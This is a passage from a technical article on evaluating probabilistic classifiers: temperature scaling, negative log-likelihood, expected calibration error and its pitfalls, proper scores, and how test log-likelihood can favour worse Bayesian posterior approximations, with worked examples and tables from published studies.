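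### The standard error of a paired difference

Both models face the same test cases, and hard cases tend to raise both losses. Subtracting the losses case by case removes this shared difficulty. If s is the standard deviation of the per-case differences and n the number of cases, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = s / √n

Suppose the two models in the worked comparison are both wrong on 4% of cases. The 95% model is then wrong alone on 1%, and the 94% model on 2%. After scaling, the losses are as follows:

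| Kind of case | Share | Loss of the 95% model | Loss of the 94% model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93% | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.011 |
| Both wrong | 4% | 2.996 | 2.813 | −0.182 |
| Only the 95% model wrong | 1% | 2.996 | 0.062 | −2.934 |
| Only the 94% model wrong | 2% | 0.051 | 2.813 | 2.762 |

The average difference is 0.028 and the standard deviation is 0.489. With 2,000 test cases the standard error is 0.011, so the gap is 2.6 standard errors. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two models' separate standard errors would give 0.020, making the gap only 1.4 standard errors. Reaching two standard errors takes about 1,200 cases with pairing and more than 4,000 without it.

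Before scaling, the paired standard deviation is high, at 0.703, because an error made at 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6 nats. The rival's unscaled lead of 0.013 has a standard error of 0.016, so it could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent. Questions about the same passage are not, and treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Yu and colleagues therefore resample whole groups of related questions, with replacement, 10,000 times and recompute the difference each time. They hold the fitted temperatures fixed, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty in T.

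Neither method accounts for variation between training runs. A paired standard error can show that one trained network beats another, but showing that one training method beats another also requires training several networks with each.

### Ensembles before and after scaling

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) make the main case for scaling before comparing, in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They studied ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks, or of several randomised versions of one network, often to get better uncertainty estimates. Their strongest baseline was the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of independently trained networks. They trained 1,024 of these networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 50 on ImageNet.

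"Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning" showed that changing the temperature could change the ranking of methods by log-likelihood, including which method came first. Its rule is that "Comparison of the log-likelihood should only be performed at the optimal temperature." It calls the log-likelihood at that temperature the calibrated log-likelihood, and the negative of this is the NLL after temperature scaling.

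The clearest reversal involved test-time augmentation, in which each network in the ensemble sees a different random crop of the image. On ImageNet, augmentation made deep ensembles more accurate but worsened their raw log-likelihood. With 50 networks, it lowered the error from 20.6% to 19.4%, and after scaling it also improved the NLL, from 0.788 to 0.739. With only five networks, augmentation worsened even the scaled NLL, from 0.823 to 0.855.

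The advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks also shrank. These methods average the predictions of networks sampled from a distribution over weights. Variational inference learns the distribution during training, while K-FAC Laplace fits a bell-shaped one around the weights of a trained network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each pass, is also an approximate Bayesian method. The table gives test error and scaled NLL on CIFAR-10 after averaging the predictions of ten samples or ten networks.

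| Method | VGG16 | ResNet110 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 5.83%, 0.223 | 4.69%, 0.150 | 3.70%, 0.125 |
| Dropout | 5.82%, 0.224 | – | 3.63%, 0.119 |
| Variational inference | 5.50%, 0.184 | 4.72%, 0.144 | 3.94%, 0.127 |
| K-FAC Laplace | 5.82%, 0.201 | 4.90%, 0.153 | 3.88%, 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.57%, 0.148 | 3.63%, 0.112 | 3.01%, 0.095 |

On ResNet110 and WideResNet, a single ordinary network with a fitted temperature roughly matches the Bayesian methods. On VGG16, variational inference and K-FAC Laplace are still clearly better. Deep ensembles do best on all three architectures, and they also make fewer errors.

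Ashukha and colleagues then used the scaled score to find the size of the deep ensemble that would match each method's performance. One hundred dropout passes through VGG16 on CIFAR-10 were equivalent to 1.1 independently trained networks. On ImageNet, 50 samples from variational inference were equivalent to 1.2.

CIFAR has no separate validation set, which makes it awkward to fit a temperature. Holding back some of the training images weakens the model, so it is no longer comparable with models trained on all of them. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set at random into two halves and scored each half with a temperature fitted on the other, so that no image contributed to the temperature used to score it. They repeated this five times and averaged the results, and they call the procedure test-time cross-validation.

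### The closer tie to accuracy

Across the ensembles that Ashukha and colleagues tested, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before scaling and above 0.95 after. If the relation is roughly linear, accuracy accounts for at least 74% of the variation in log-likelihood before scaling and 90% after.

The rise is expected, given the two terms of the score. Scaling removes most of the calibration term, which reflects overconfidence and can vary a good deal among equally accurate networks. The refinement term remains, and accuracy limits how low it can go. Scaling therefore makes a comparison fairer, because it doesn't penalize a model for miscalibration that adjusting one number can fix, but it also strengthens the objection that NLL rewards accuracy. A researcher who reports only the scaled score may credit a model with better uncertainty when it mostly has a lower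 error rate.

The scaled score still adds information despite the correlation. In the table above, the ordinary VGG16 network and its K-FAC Laplace version have almost the same error, 5.83% and 5.82%, but their scaled NLLs are 0.223 and 0.201. The published standard deviations are 0.002 and 0.007, so the gap is probably real. Since the accuracies nearly match, it must come from how the two methods spread their probabilities.

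### Dropout and its lower error

A well-known 2016 paper by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani compared dropout with two other ways of estimating uncertainty on ten regression datasets. Dropout had a better or comparable log-likelihood on all ten, but on nine it also had a lower root mean squared error, the usual measure of how far predictions are from outcomes. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) conclude that the likelihoods alone do not show whether dropout estimated the uncertainty better or just predicted better.

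The formula for the score shows how this can happen. If a model reports a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its loss on an outcome y is

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose one model has a root mean squared error of 1 and predicts σ = 1, which is the right size. Its average loss is 1.419. A second model has an error of 0.8 but also predicts σ = 1, which is 25% too wide. Its average loss is lower, at 1.239, even though its uncertainty estimate is worse. Rescaling σ, the regression counterpart of temperature scaling, would reduce the second model's loss to 1.196. The gap between the models would then be 0.223, all of it due to accuracy.

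The criticism shows only that we can't tell from the published likelihoods whether dropout scored better because of its lower error or because of better uncertainty estimates. It doesn't show that dropout's uncertainty estimates were worse, and the lower error is useful in itself.

### Holding accuracy fixed

One way to separate differences in uncertainty from differences in accuracy is to compare models of matched accuracy, as Saran and colleagues did for their genomics models. The match has to be close. For a calibrated two-class model that gives every case the same confidence, a one-point gain in accuracy lowers NLL by about 0.03 nats near 95% accuracy and about 0.014 near 80%. On WideResNet in the table above, the four methods other than the deep ensemble differ by only 0.008 in NLL, so even half a point of accuracy can outweigh the effect under study.

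Matching can also introduce new differences. Stopping one network's training early so that its accuracy matches another's also changes its calibration and how well it separates the classes. Two models with equal overall accuracy may also fail on different kinds of cases.

With many models, a researcher can instead plot NLL against accuracy, fit a line and judge each model by its distance from the line. This avoids the need for matched pairs, but the distances depend on the shape of the line. Suppose three calibrated two-class models each give every case the same confidence and are right 80%, 90% and 95% of the time. Their NLLs are 0.500, 0.325 and 0.199. A straight line through the outer two predicts 0.299 for the middle one, which therefore looks 0.026 worse than expected although it is the same kind of model as the others. Differences in size or architecture also affect the distances. If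 most of the Bayesian models in the sample are also the larger ones, the fit may attribute the effect of size to the Bayesian method. If a method improves both accuracy and uncertainty, its distance from the line reflects only the improvement in NLL that accuracy does not predict.

Applying several uncertainty methods to the same trained network removes differences in architecture and training, but most methods still change some predictions. K-FAC Laplace raised the error on ResNet110 from 4.69% to 4.90% with ten samples and to 5.81% with one. The original network also needs its own fitted temperature, because otherwise the method may seem to give an improvement that temperature scaling alone would have given. Results from one network may not hold for others. K-FAC Laplace lowered the scaled NLL by 0.022 on VGG16 but raised it by 0.003 on ResNet110.

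### Six language models on French questions

Yu and colleagues published the numbers needed for most of the procedure. They tested six open language models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on seven French multiple-choice tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and rating product reviews. For each question, they used softmax to turn the model's log-probabilities for the answer options into probabilities. They fitted one temperature per model on 840 held-out questions and tested on 3,360 others. The table gives the results for questions in which they had misspelled 2.5% to 5% of the words.

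| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80.5% | 0.042 | 0.019 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.1% | 0.167 | 0.037 | 0.891 | 0.598 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.0% | 0.058 | 0.021 | 0.579 | 0.565 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.7% | 0.162 | 0.057 | 0.796 | 0.634 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.668 | 0.663 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 0.241 | 0.057 | 1.127 | 0.921 |

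The tasks have between two and five options, and giving each option equal probability would score 1.179 on average. Before scaling, Gemma-3-4B scores only slightly better, although it answers 62% of the questions correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Before scaling, every Qwen model has a lower NLL than every Gemma model, and Gemma-3-12B has a lower NLL than the larger and more accurate Gemma-3-27B. After scaling, NLL ranks the models in the same order as accuracy, except for two that are almost tied at 78% accuracy. Across the six models, the correlation between accuracy and NLL goes from −0.81 before scaling to −0.99 after. Gemma-3-4B, which is far less accurate than the rest, strongly affects the correlation before scaling. Without it, the correlation goes from −0.32 to −0.96. Six models is a small sample, but Ashukha and colleagues found the same pattern for image classifiers.

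Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B are a good pair to compare because their accuracies differ by only two questions out of 3,360. Their NLLs differ by 0.312 before scaling and 0.033 after it, so almost nine tenths of the gap came from overconfidence that a single scaling parameter could correct. The remaining 0.033 favours Qwen3-14B, and overall accuracy can't explain it.

The gap of 0.033 could still be due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran paired tests, but these compare each model's results on correct and misspelled questions, not one model with another. With 3,360 independent questions, the gap exceeds two standard errors only if the per-question differences have a standard deviation below about 0.96. The standard deviation was 0.49 in the invented example above, but it could well be higher for real models choosing among more answer options. Some of the questions also share a passage, so they may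 not be independent.

If the gap is real, it may not come from refinement alone. The same temperature applies to all seven tasks, but the models' miscalibration varied between them. Before scaling, Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.27 to 0.31 on the product reviews, depending on the kind of misspelling, and 0.02 to 0.05 on judging which of two actions is more moral. A temperature that corrects its confidence on the reviews would make it underconfident about the moral judgments. Some of the 0.033 gap that remains after scaling may therefore be miscalibration within tasks, which a separate temperature for each task could remove.

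## Choosing between the score and a calibration error

Because NLL mixes accuracy with calibration, many researchers report the two separately, as accuracy and ECE. But these two numbers don't measure how well a classifier tells easy cases from hard ones, as the invented classifiers B and C showed.

### A constant with almost no calibration error

A classifier that is right on 85% of cases and always reports 85% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which predictions are more likely to be wrong.

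Chidambaram and Ge built such a classifier from the most downloaded vision transformer in timm, a library of pretrained image models. They split ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 10,000 for fitting and 40,000 for testing. They kept every predicted class, replaced every confidence with the network's accuracy on the 10,000 images, and divided the remaining probability evenly among the other 999 classes. The table compares this classifier with three ordinary recalibration methods. One of them, histogram binning, replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. All values in the table are multiplied by 100.

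| Version of the network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| One constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

On accuracy and ECE alone, the constant is the best of the five. Its NLL, however, is more than twice that of the original network. (The two infinite values arise because those methods gave some true classes a probability of zero.)

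The constant's NLL follows from the accuracy. The loss is −ln 0.8514 = 0.161 on the 85.14% of images classified correctly and −ln(0.1486/999) = 8.813 on the rest, which averages to 1.447. About 0.42 of this is the entropy of an 85% chance of being right, which remains because the constant gives easy and hard images the same confidence. The other 1.03 comes from spreading the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes, which discards the network's information about what else the image might show. Much of the jump in NLL therefore comes from how Chidambaram and Ge filled in the other classes. The Brier score is much less sensitive to that choice, and the constant still scores worst on it.

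No one would publish this trick as a serious method, but readers could miss a milder version in a paper that reports only accuracy and calibration error. Chidambaram and Ge found several influential papers that report only these two measures, including a 2019 study of Mixup, a technique that trains networks on blends of images. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

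Research on language models has the same problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes calibration as the field's main criterion for confidence estimates and notes that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, reports calibration error as a central result. A model that always states its average accuracy would have a calibration error of zero. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which study the confidence that language models state in their answers, warn of this problem and also use the Brier score.

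One version of the Brier score compares only the stated confidence with whether the answer was right. Chidambaram and Ge show that this version can mislead when a model chooses among many classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes always picks a wrong one and gives it a probability of 0.002. This version gives the classifier a score of 0.000004, which is almost perfect, while its Brier score over all the classes is about 0.999. The full version can't be computed when a language model states only one confidence, so a reader also needs the accuracy.

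### Bins, small test sets and the other classes

ECE also depends on choices unrelated to the classifier, such as where to put the bin edges. Suppose half of a set of predictions have 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time. If one bin covers everything from 50% to 100%, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 75% raises the ECE to 0.10.

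Narrower bins let fewer errors cancel but add noise. If a researcher sorts 1,000 test cases from a perfectly calibrated classifier, all with confidence close to 80%, into ten bins of 100, chance alone will move each bin's accuracy about three points from 80% on average, so the ECE will be near 0.03. With forty bins of 25, it will be about 0.06. Binning also affected Chidambaram and Ge's results, where the temperature-scaled transformer had an error of 2.59 with fifteen bins of equal width and 5.46 with bins adapted to hold equal numbers of cases.

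Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, analysed how this noise depends on the size of the test set. On average the ECE estimate is too high, and it falls as the test set grows. It falls faster for better calibrated models, so the bias is worst for the models on which researchers most want to measure progress. In their experiments on image classifiers, the usual estimators often understated the benefit of recalibration on small test sets, sometimes so much that recalibration seemed to do harm.

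Another fault of the usual multi-class ECE is that it measures calibration only for the predicted class. Suppose a classifier gives every photograph in a group a 70% probability of cat, 25% of dog and 5% of fox, and the true frequencies in the group are 70%, 5% and 25%. The ECE is zero, although foxes are five times as common as predicted, while the calibration term of the NLL is 0.322 nats. Gruber and Buettner prove that even calibration errors that measure each class separately can be zero when the full probability vectors are far from calibrated.

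### Judging a classifier and diagnosing it

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude that calibration errors should play no part in judging a classifier. Users need probabilities that are calibrated and that also separate the classes, and the expected value of a proper score measures both. Reporting ECE beside accuracy doesn't settle which classifier is better when one has the better ECE and the other the better accuracy. In their view, calibration measures are a tool for developers, who can use them to check whether a classifier needs recalibration, much as they use learning curves to help detect overfitting.

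The NLL is easier to read when divided by the NLL of a baseline that always predicts the class frequencies. A ratio above 1 means the classifier does worse than this baseline, which ignores the input. An NLL of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.58 on a balanced two-class test set and 1.23 on one with a 90:10 split.

For diagnosis they propose the calibration loss:

calibration loss = score before recalibration − score after recalibration

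They usually report it as a percentage of the score before recalibration. As in the cross-validation that Ashukha and colleagues used, the developer never scores a case with a recalibration fitted on that case. The bins of an ordinary ECE have no such safeguard. Ferrer and Ramos recalibrate with

p′ = softmax(α ln p + β)

where α is one number and β holds one constant per class. Without the constants this is temperature scaling. The constants correct a classifier that expects some class too often, which a temperature can't do. In simulations where the classifier assumed the wrong class frequencies, a calibration loss based on temperature scaling missed most of the problem.

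The table shows some of their results on real systems. The voice system decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker, and GPT-2, an early language model, labels the sentiment of sentences after seeing four examples. The other three classify CIFAR photographs.

| System | Normalised NLL before | Normalised NLL after | Share of NLL removed | ECE before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice comparison | 1.966 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 0.018 |
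| GPT-2, sentiment | 1.073 | 0.404 | 62.4% | 0.344 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 17.2% | 0.039 |
| RepVGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.092 | 0.074 | 19.9% | 0.032 |
| RepVGG, CIFAR-100 | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.8% | 0.056 |

The voice system has the lowest ECE in the table and the worst normalised score. Only about 2% of its recording pairs came from the same speaker, yet it was wrong on roughly 8% of pairs, so it must often have judged different speakers to be the same. Its confidence in its decisions was about right on average, which is all this ECE checks. Recalibration removed nearly all the loss. It also cut GPT-2's error rate from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 11%.

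The two CIFAR-10 networks show why Ferrer and Ramos would not choose a system by its calibration. After recalibration, ResNet-20 is well calibrated and scores 0.101. RepVGG without recalibration is clearly miscalibrated but has a better score, 0.092, because it makes fewer errors. If nobody can change either system, they would pick RepVGG.

The last row is harder to interpret. An ECE of 0.056 suggests that the CIFAR-100 network is poorly calibrated, but recalibration removes only 0.8% of its NLL. Ferrer and Ramos suggest that ECE exaggerates the problem because it considers only the predicted class and ignores the other 99, whose probabilities may be good. They also concede that their recalibration method may be too simple to fix the problem.

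Later work gives reason to take that second explanation seriously. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration estimates on data where the true calibration error was known exactly. To create the data, they took the predictions of 344 classifiers on tabular data, fitted a model of how often each prediction was right, and drew new labels from that model. Their own estimator, like the calibration loss, measures how much a recalibration fitted on other cases improves a score. Such an estimate is too low on average, because any imperfection in the recalibration shrinks the gain. For errors derived from the Brier score, it typically recovered only 37% of the true value with two classes and 30% with more. Temperature scaling and a richer scaling method recovered 4% to 14% with more than two classes.

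A small calibration loss is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is calibrated, while a large one, measured on cases not used in the fit, is good evidence that it isn't. Many classifiers in the benchmark had little miscalibration, and the estimates may do better where it is larger.

### The case for calibration

A hospital might send a patient home when a classifier gives at least a 99% chance that the patient is healthy, and plan for one missed illness per hundred patients sent home. If it uses the overconfident model A from earlier, which is right only 95% of the time when it states 99%, it will miss five. The hospital needs the stated 99% to be accurate, and it can't check that from A's low NLL, which is a single total.

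Ferrer and Ramos themselves give the theoretical basis for this argument. When a classifier is calibrated, a user who takes its probabilities at face value makes the best decisions possible from its output. A low NLL does not guarantee this. They reply that the guarantee covers only the information in the output, so it also holds for a forecaster who always states the class frequencies.

That is a good reason not to choose a classifier by its calibration error. But Ferrer and Ramos go further and write that if nobody can change the system, reporting its calibration "has no practical role". The hospital could change its own rule without changing the classifier, by requiring a second test or preparing for five missed illnesses, but to do that it has to know that the classifier's 99% predictions are right 95% of the time. Reading 99% as 95% is itself a recalibration, as Ferrer and Ramos could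 answer, but the hospital still needs the calibration figures to do it.

### Proposals that try to serve both purposes

Gruber and Buettner derive what they call a proper calibration error from each proper score. For NLL, it is the calibration term in the score's decomposition. If the score is strictly proper, this error is zero only when the whole probability vector is calibrated, so it detects the kind of miscalibration that was missed in the example of the fox photographs.

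They also prove that the change in calibration error can be measured without binning predictions or estimating the error itself. Methods such as temperature scaling leave the refinement term unchanged, so the change they make in the expected score equals the change in the calibration error. For the vision transformer, temperature scaling lowered the NLL from 0.654 to 0.568, which means it reduced the calibration term by about 0.085 nats. In their experiments, the square root of the Brier score gave stable estimates of improvement at every test-set size.

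The same idea is much weaker as a measure of one model's calibration. Gruber and Buettner use the Brier score itself as an upper limit on a model's calibration error. The limit is tight for very accurate models, but a two-class model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its predicted class a probability of 80% has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.32.

Other researchers start from the user's decisions. They call a calibration measure *actionable* if a small value guarantees that acting on the probabilities leads to little loss, and *testable* if it can be estimated from a finite test set. These aims conflict. Suppose a forecaster states 49.9% whenever an event is certain to happen and 50.1% whenever it is certain not to. Changing every forecast to 50% would make him perfectly calibrated, so his distance from calibration, another proposed measure, is 0.001. Yet anyone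 who acts when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every time. His ECE is 0.501 if a bin edge falls at 50% and almost zero if one bin covers 45% to 55%.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) argues that ECE without bins is actionable but not testable, and that the distance from calibration is testable but not actionable. It proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, the largest total gap between forecasts and outcomes over any interval of stated probabilities. This measure detects the miscalibration of the forecaster above, because the interval from 50.1% upwards contains only events that never happen. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that covers every kind of decision maker, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE, another measure that is both testable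 and actionable.

These measures fix ECE's dependence on bins. But any measure of calibration must still give a good score to a classifier that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every input, because that classifier is calibrated.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) address this in *Beyond ECE* by reporting two numbers, the Calibrated Size Ratio and confidence-weighted accuracy. The Calibrated Size Ratio is the sum of 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong predictions, divided by the number of all predictions. It is about 1 for calibrated confidences. A classifier with 99% confidence and 95% accuracy scores 0.05/0.01 = 5, so it makes five times as many errors as its confidence implies. One with 54% confidence and 50% accuracy has the same ECE, 0.04, but scores only 1.09. Confidence-weighted accuracy is the sum of the confidences of correct predictions divided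 by the sum of all confidences. It equals plain accuracy when every prediction has the same confidence.

Confidence-weighted accuracy is not a proper score. Suppose a calibrated model states 99% on half its cases and 61% on the other half. Its confidence-weighted accuracy is 0.845, but it could raise this to 0.863 by stating 99.9% and 50% instead. The size ratio would then rise to about 5.4, which would show the exaggeration, so the two numbers need to be reported together. Even together, they can't rank two models when each model does better on one of them. A single error at a confidence very near 1 can also dominate the size ratio, even more than it would dominate the NLL.

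A diagram can show more than one or two numbers can. Chidambaram and Ge draw the reliability curve with a band around it, whose width at each confidence shows the part of the loss that miscalibration doesn't explain. They also plot how often the model produces each confidence. A constant confidence appears as a single peak with a very wide band. For the vision transformer, the ordinary reliability diagram made histogram binning look bad at confidences around 20%, but the added plot showed that the model almost never produced them.

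*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) compares many models in one plot, with miscalibration on one axis, discrimination (how well the outputs separate the classes) on the other, and lines joining points with the same Brier score. Resin used the plot to re-examine a 2022 study by Chirag Gupta and Aaditya Ramdas, who had found that applying histogram binning to each class separately gave the best class-wise calibration error, as long as the resulting probabilities were not rescaled to sum to one. Their study reported neither accuracy nor a proper score. The table gives Resin's results for the Brier score and its parts, averaged over the classes and seven networks and multiplied by 100.

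| Data and method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination (higher is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original networks | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, histogram binning | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed isotonic regression | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, original networks | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-100, histogram binning | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
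| CIFAR-100, smoothed isotonic regression | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning cut the calibration error, as Gupta and Ramdas had reported, but it more than doubled the Brier score and the number of errors. The smoothed isotonic method, whose probabilities Resin rescaled to sum to one, reduced miscalibration less but kept the networks' ability to separate the classes. The calibration result also depends on the definition, since these figures measure calibration for each class separately. Under the stricter definition, which covers the whole probability vector, Resin found a large miscalibration for the unscaled histogram method.

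### What to report

The proper score should decide between classifiers, and a calibration check should decide whether people can take the probabilities at face value. A report that supports both decisions can be short. For the vision transformer it would contain the following:

| Quantity | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.1% | Shows how far errors may explain a gap in NLL |
| NLL | 0.654 | Ranks the model as it stands |
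| NLL of always stating the class frequencies | about 6.91 | Gives the NLL a scale |
| NLL after temperature scaling | 0.568 | Ranks the model if its owner will recalibrate it |
| Share of NLL removed | 13% | Shows whether recalibration is worth the trouble |
| ECE before and after, 15 equal-width bins | 0.094, 0.026 | Gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy |

The ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, or at which confidences, so a reliability diagram should accompany it, with the number of cases at each confidence. Both should be computed from the probabilities that users will receive. If the owner will not recalibrate the model, an excellent ECE after temperature scaling is of no use to them.

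The ECE also needs to be reported with the number of bins, the size of the test set and the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. A researcher can estimate that value by drawing random outcomes from the stated confidences, computing the ECE, and averaging the results of a few hundred repetitions. Lane describes a related method, consistency resampling, for judging the uncertainty of any calibration measure. With 40,000 images and fifteen bins, chance contributes less than 0.008 on average, so the 0.026 that remains after temperature scaling is real miscalibration. With a few hundred images, an ECE of 0.026 could be due to chance.

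If a class matters even when the classifier doesn't predict it, such as a dangerous tumour that the classifier gives a probability of 5%, the report also needs a reliability diagram for that class.

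## Testing whether a model knows what it has not learned

NLL and the calibration errors score one set of probabilities per case, which doesn't show whether a classifier's doubt comes from noisy data (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the model's limited knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow.

An ordinary network gives one probability vector and has no separate way to express epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods and deep ensembles average the predictions of many networks, and disagreement among those networks represents epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian method starts with a prior probability distribution over the network's weights and updates it on the training data to get a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data well.

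### Two ensembles with the same score

Suppose two ensembles classify the same photograph. In one, every member gives "cat" a probability of 0.5. In the other, half the members give it 0 and half give it 1. *JUCAL* compares the first ensemble to several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who make contradictory diagnoses.

Both ensembles have an average prediction of 0.5, so both have a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693 whichever animal the photograph shows. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, give the usual formula for telling them apart. If pₘ is the prediction of member m, M is the number of members and p̄ is their average, then

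H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the members' average entropy, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, called mutual information, measures how far the members' predictions are from their average and estimates epistemic uncertainty.

| Members' probabilities for cat | Average | NLL | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
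|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The last two columns are the ensembles' own estimates, computed without labels. Either ensemble's estimates could be wrong about the source of its uncertainty without affecting its NLL for this photograph.

### Better scores from worse approximations

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic neural network, so researchers approximate it. They often treat a higher test log-likelihood (the NLL with its sign reversed) as evidence of a more accurate approximation. Two studies found cases where this does not hold.

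Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they used as the reference for the true posterior. In one regression task, they drew 80 noisy training points from a cubic curve, leaving a gap between −1 and 1. The reference method's predictions became wider in the gap. Probabilistic backpropagation, a faster approximation, had the same average prediction but far too little uncertainty. Yet on test points spread evenly across the whole range, its log-likelihood was −0.25, against −0.42 for the reference (higher is better). The curve is almost flat in the gap, so the average prediction was close to the truth there and the narrow forecast was not penalized.

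In a second task, the curve varied more and the prior suited it better. The reference scored −1.40 and probabilistic backpropagation scored −106.78. Test log-likelihood indicated quality reasonably well in this task, but not perfectly, since one method scored higher than the ensemble even though Yao and colleagues judged its fit to be worse.

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, produced a similar reversal with a straight-line model. They generated 100 points around a line with a slope of 1, with noise that grew with the input x, and fitted a model that assumes constant noise. The exact posterior put the slope between 0.63 and 1.07 with 95% probability. They then widened a close approximation to this posterior in steps. Each step moved it further from the exact posterior but raised the test log-likelihood on 10,000 new points. The widest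 version had the best score and an interval from −0.29 to 1.99. Because that interval includes zero, a researcher who chose the approximation by its score would no longer conclude that x has any effect.

This can also happen without deliberate stretching. In another experiment, they tuned a standard approximation method, SWAG, by its test log-likelihood. The setting with the best score gave the worst approximation of the five they tried. Its interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], compared with [−1.96, −1.79] for the exact posterior.

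### Why the score prefers the wrong posterior

The expected NLL equals H(q) + KL(q‖p̄), where q is the data distribution and p̄ is the averaged prediction. The exact posterior does not appear in this formula, so an approximation gets a good score if p̄ is close to q, whether or not the approximation is close to the exact posterior.

In the straight-line example, the model assumes a noise variance of 1, but the noise in the data has an average variance of about 1.8. The exact posterior has little uncertainty about the line, so its predictions have a variance of only about 1.03. The published interval for the widest approximation implies an average predictive variance of about 1.7. Its extra uncertainty about the line made up for the missing noise. This improved the predictions but misrepresented the evidence about the slope.

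Correct models can show the same effect when data are scarce. With ten training points and a correctly specified model, Deshpande and colleagues found that some widened posteriors scored better than the exact one, although widening them further eventually lowered the score. Given enough data, a correct model's exact posterior makes predictions close to the true distribution, so the effect should disappear. But they argue that essentially every real analysis uses a model that is wrong in some way.

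### What carries over to classifiers

Most of this evidence comes from regression, but the same formula applies to classification. Suppose a classifier has seen three photographs of one kind, all of cats, and has a uniform prior over the share of cats. The exact posterior gives the next photograph a 4/5 chance of showing a cat. A sharpened posterior that counts each photograph three times gives it 10/11. If 95% of such photographs really show cats, the expected NLL is 0.292 for the exact posterior and 0.210 for the sharpened one. If only half do, the losses are 0.916 and 1.247. The exact posterior has the best expected score averaged over the prior, but the photographs in a test set come from a population with one true share of cats, and the sharpened posterior may score better at that share.

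Yao and colleagues also ran a two-class task. One approximation in that task had less uncertainty than the reference but the same test log-likelihood, so the score could not distinguish them.

According to *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), Florian Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020, in larger-scale experiments on image classifiers, that the standard Bayesian posterior predicted poorly and a sharpened one did much better. They called this the cold posterior effect. The temperature here sharpens the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling rescales the logits of a finished model. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reviews several proposed causes, including a poor description of label noise, and concludes that none fully explains the effect.

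The direction of the error can differ between models. Widening the posterior raised the score in the straight-line example, whereas sharpening it improves the predictions of image networks. A good NLL therefore doesn't show whether an approximation has too much or too little epistemic uncertainty.

### When prediction is the goal

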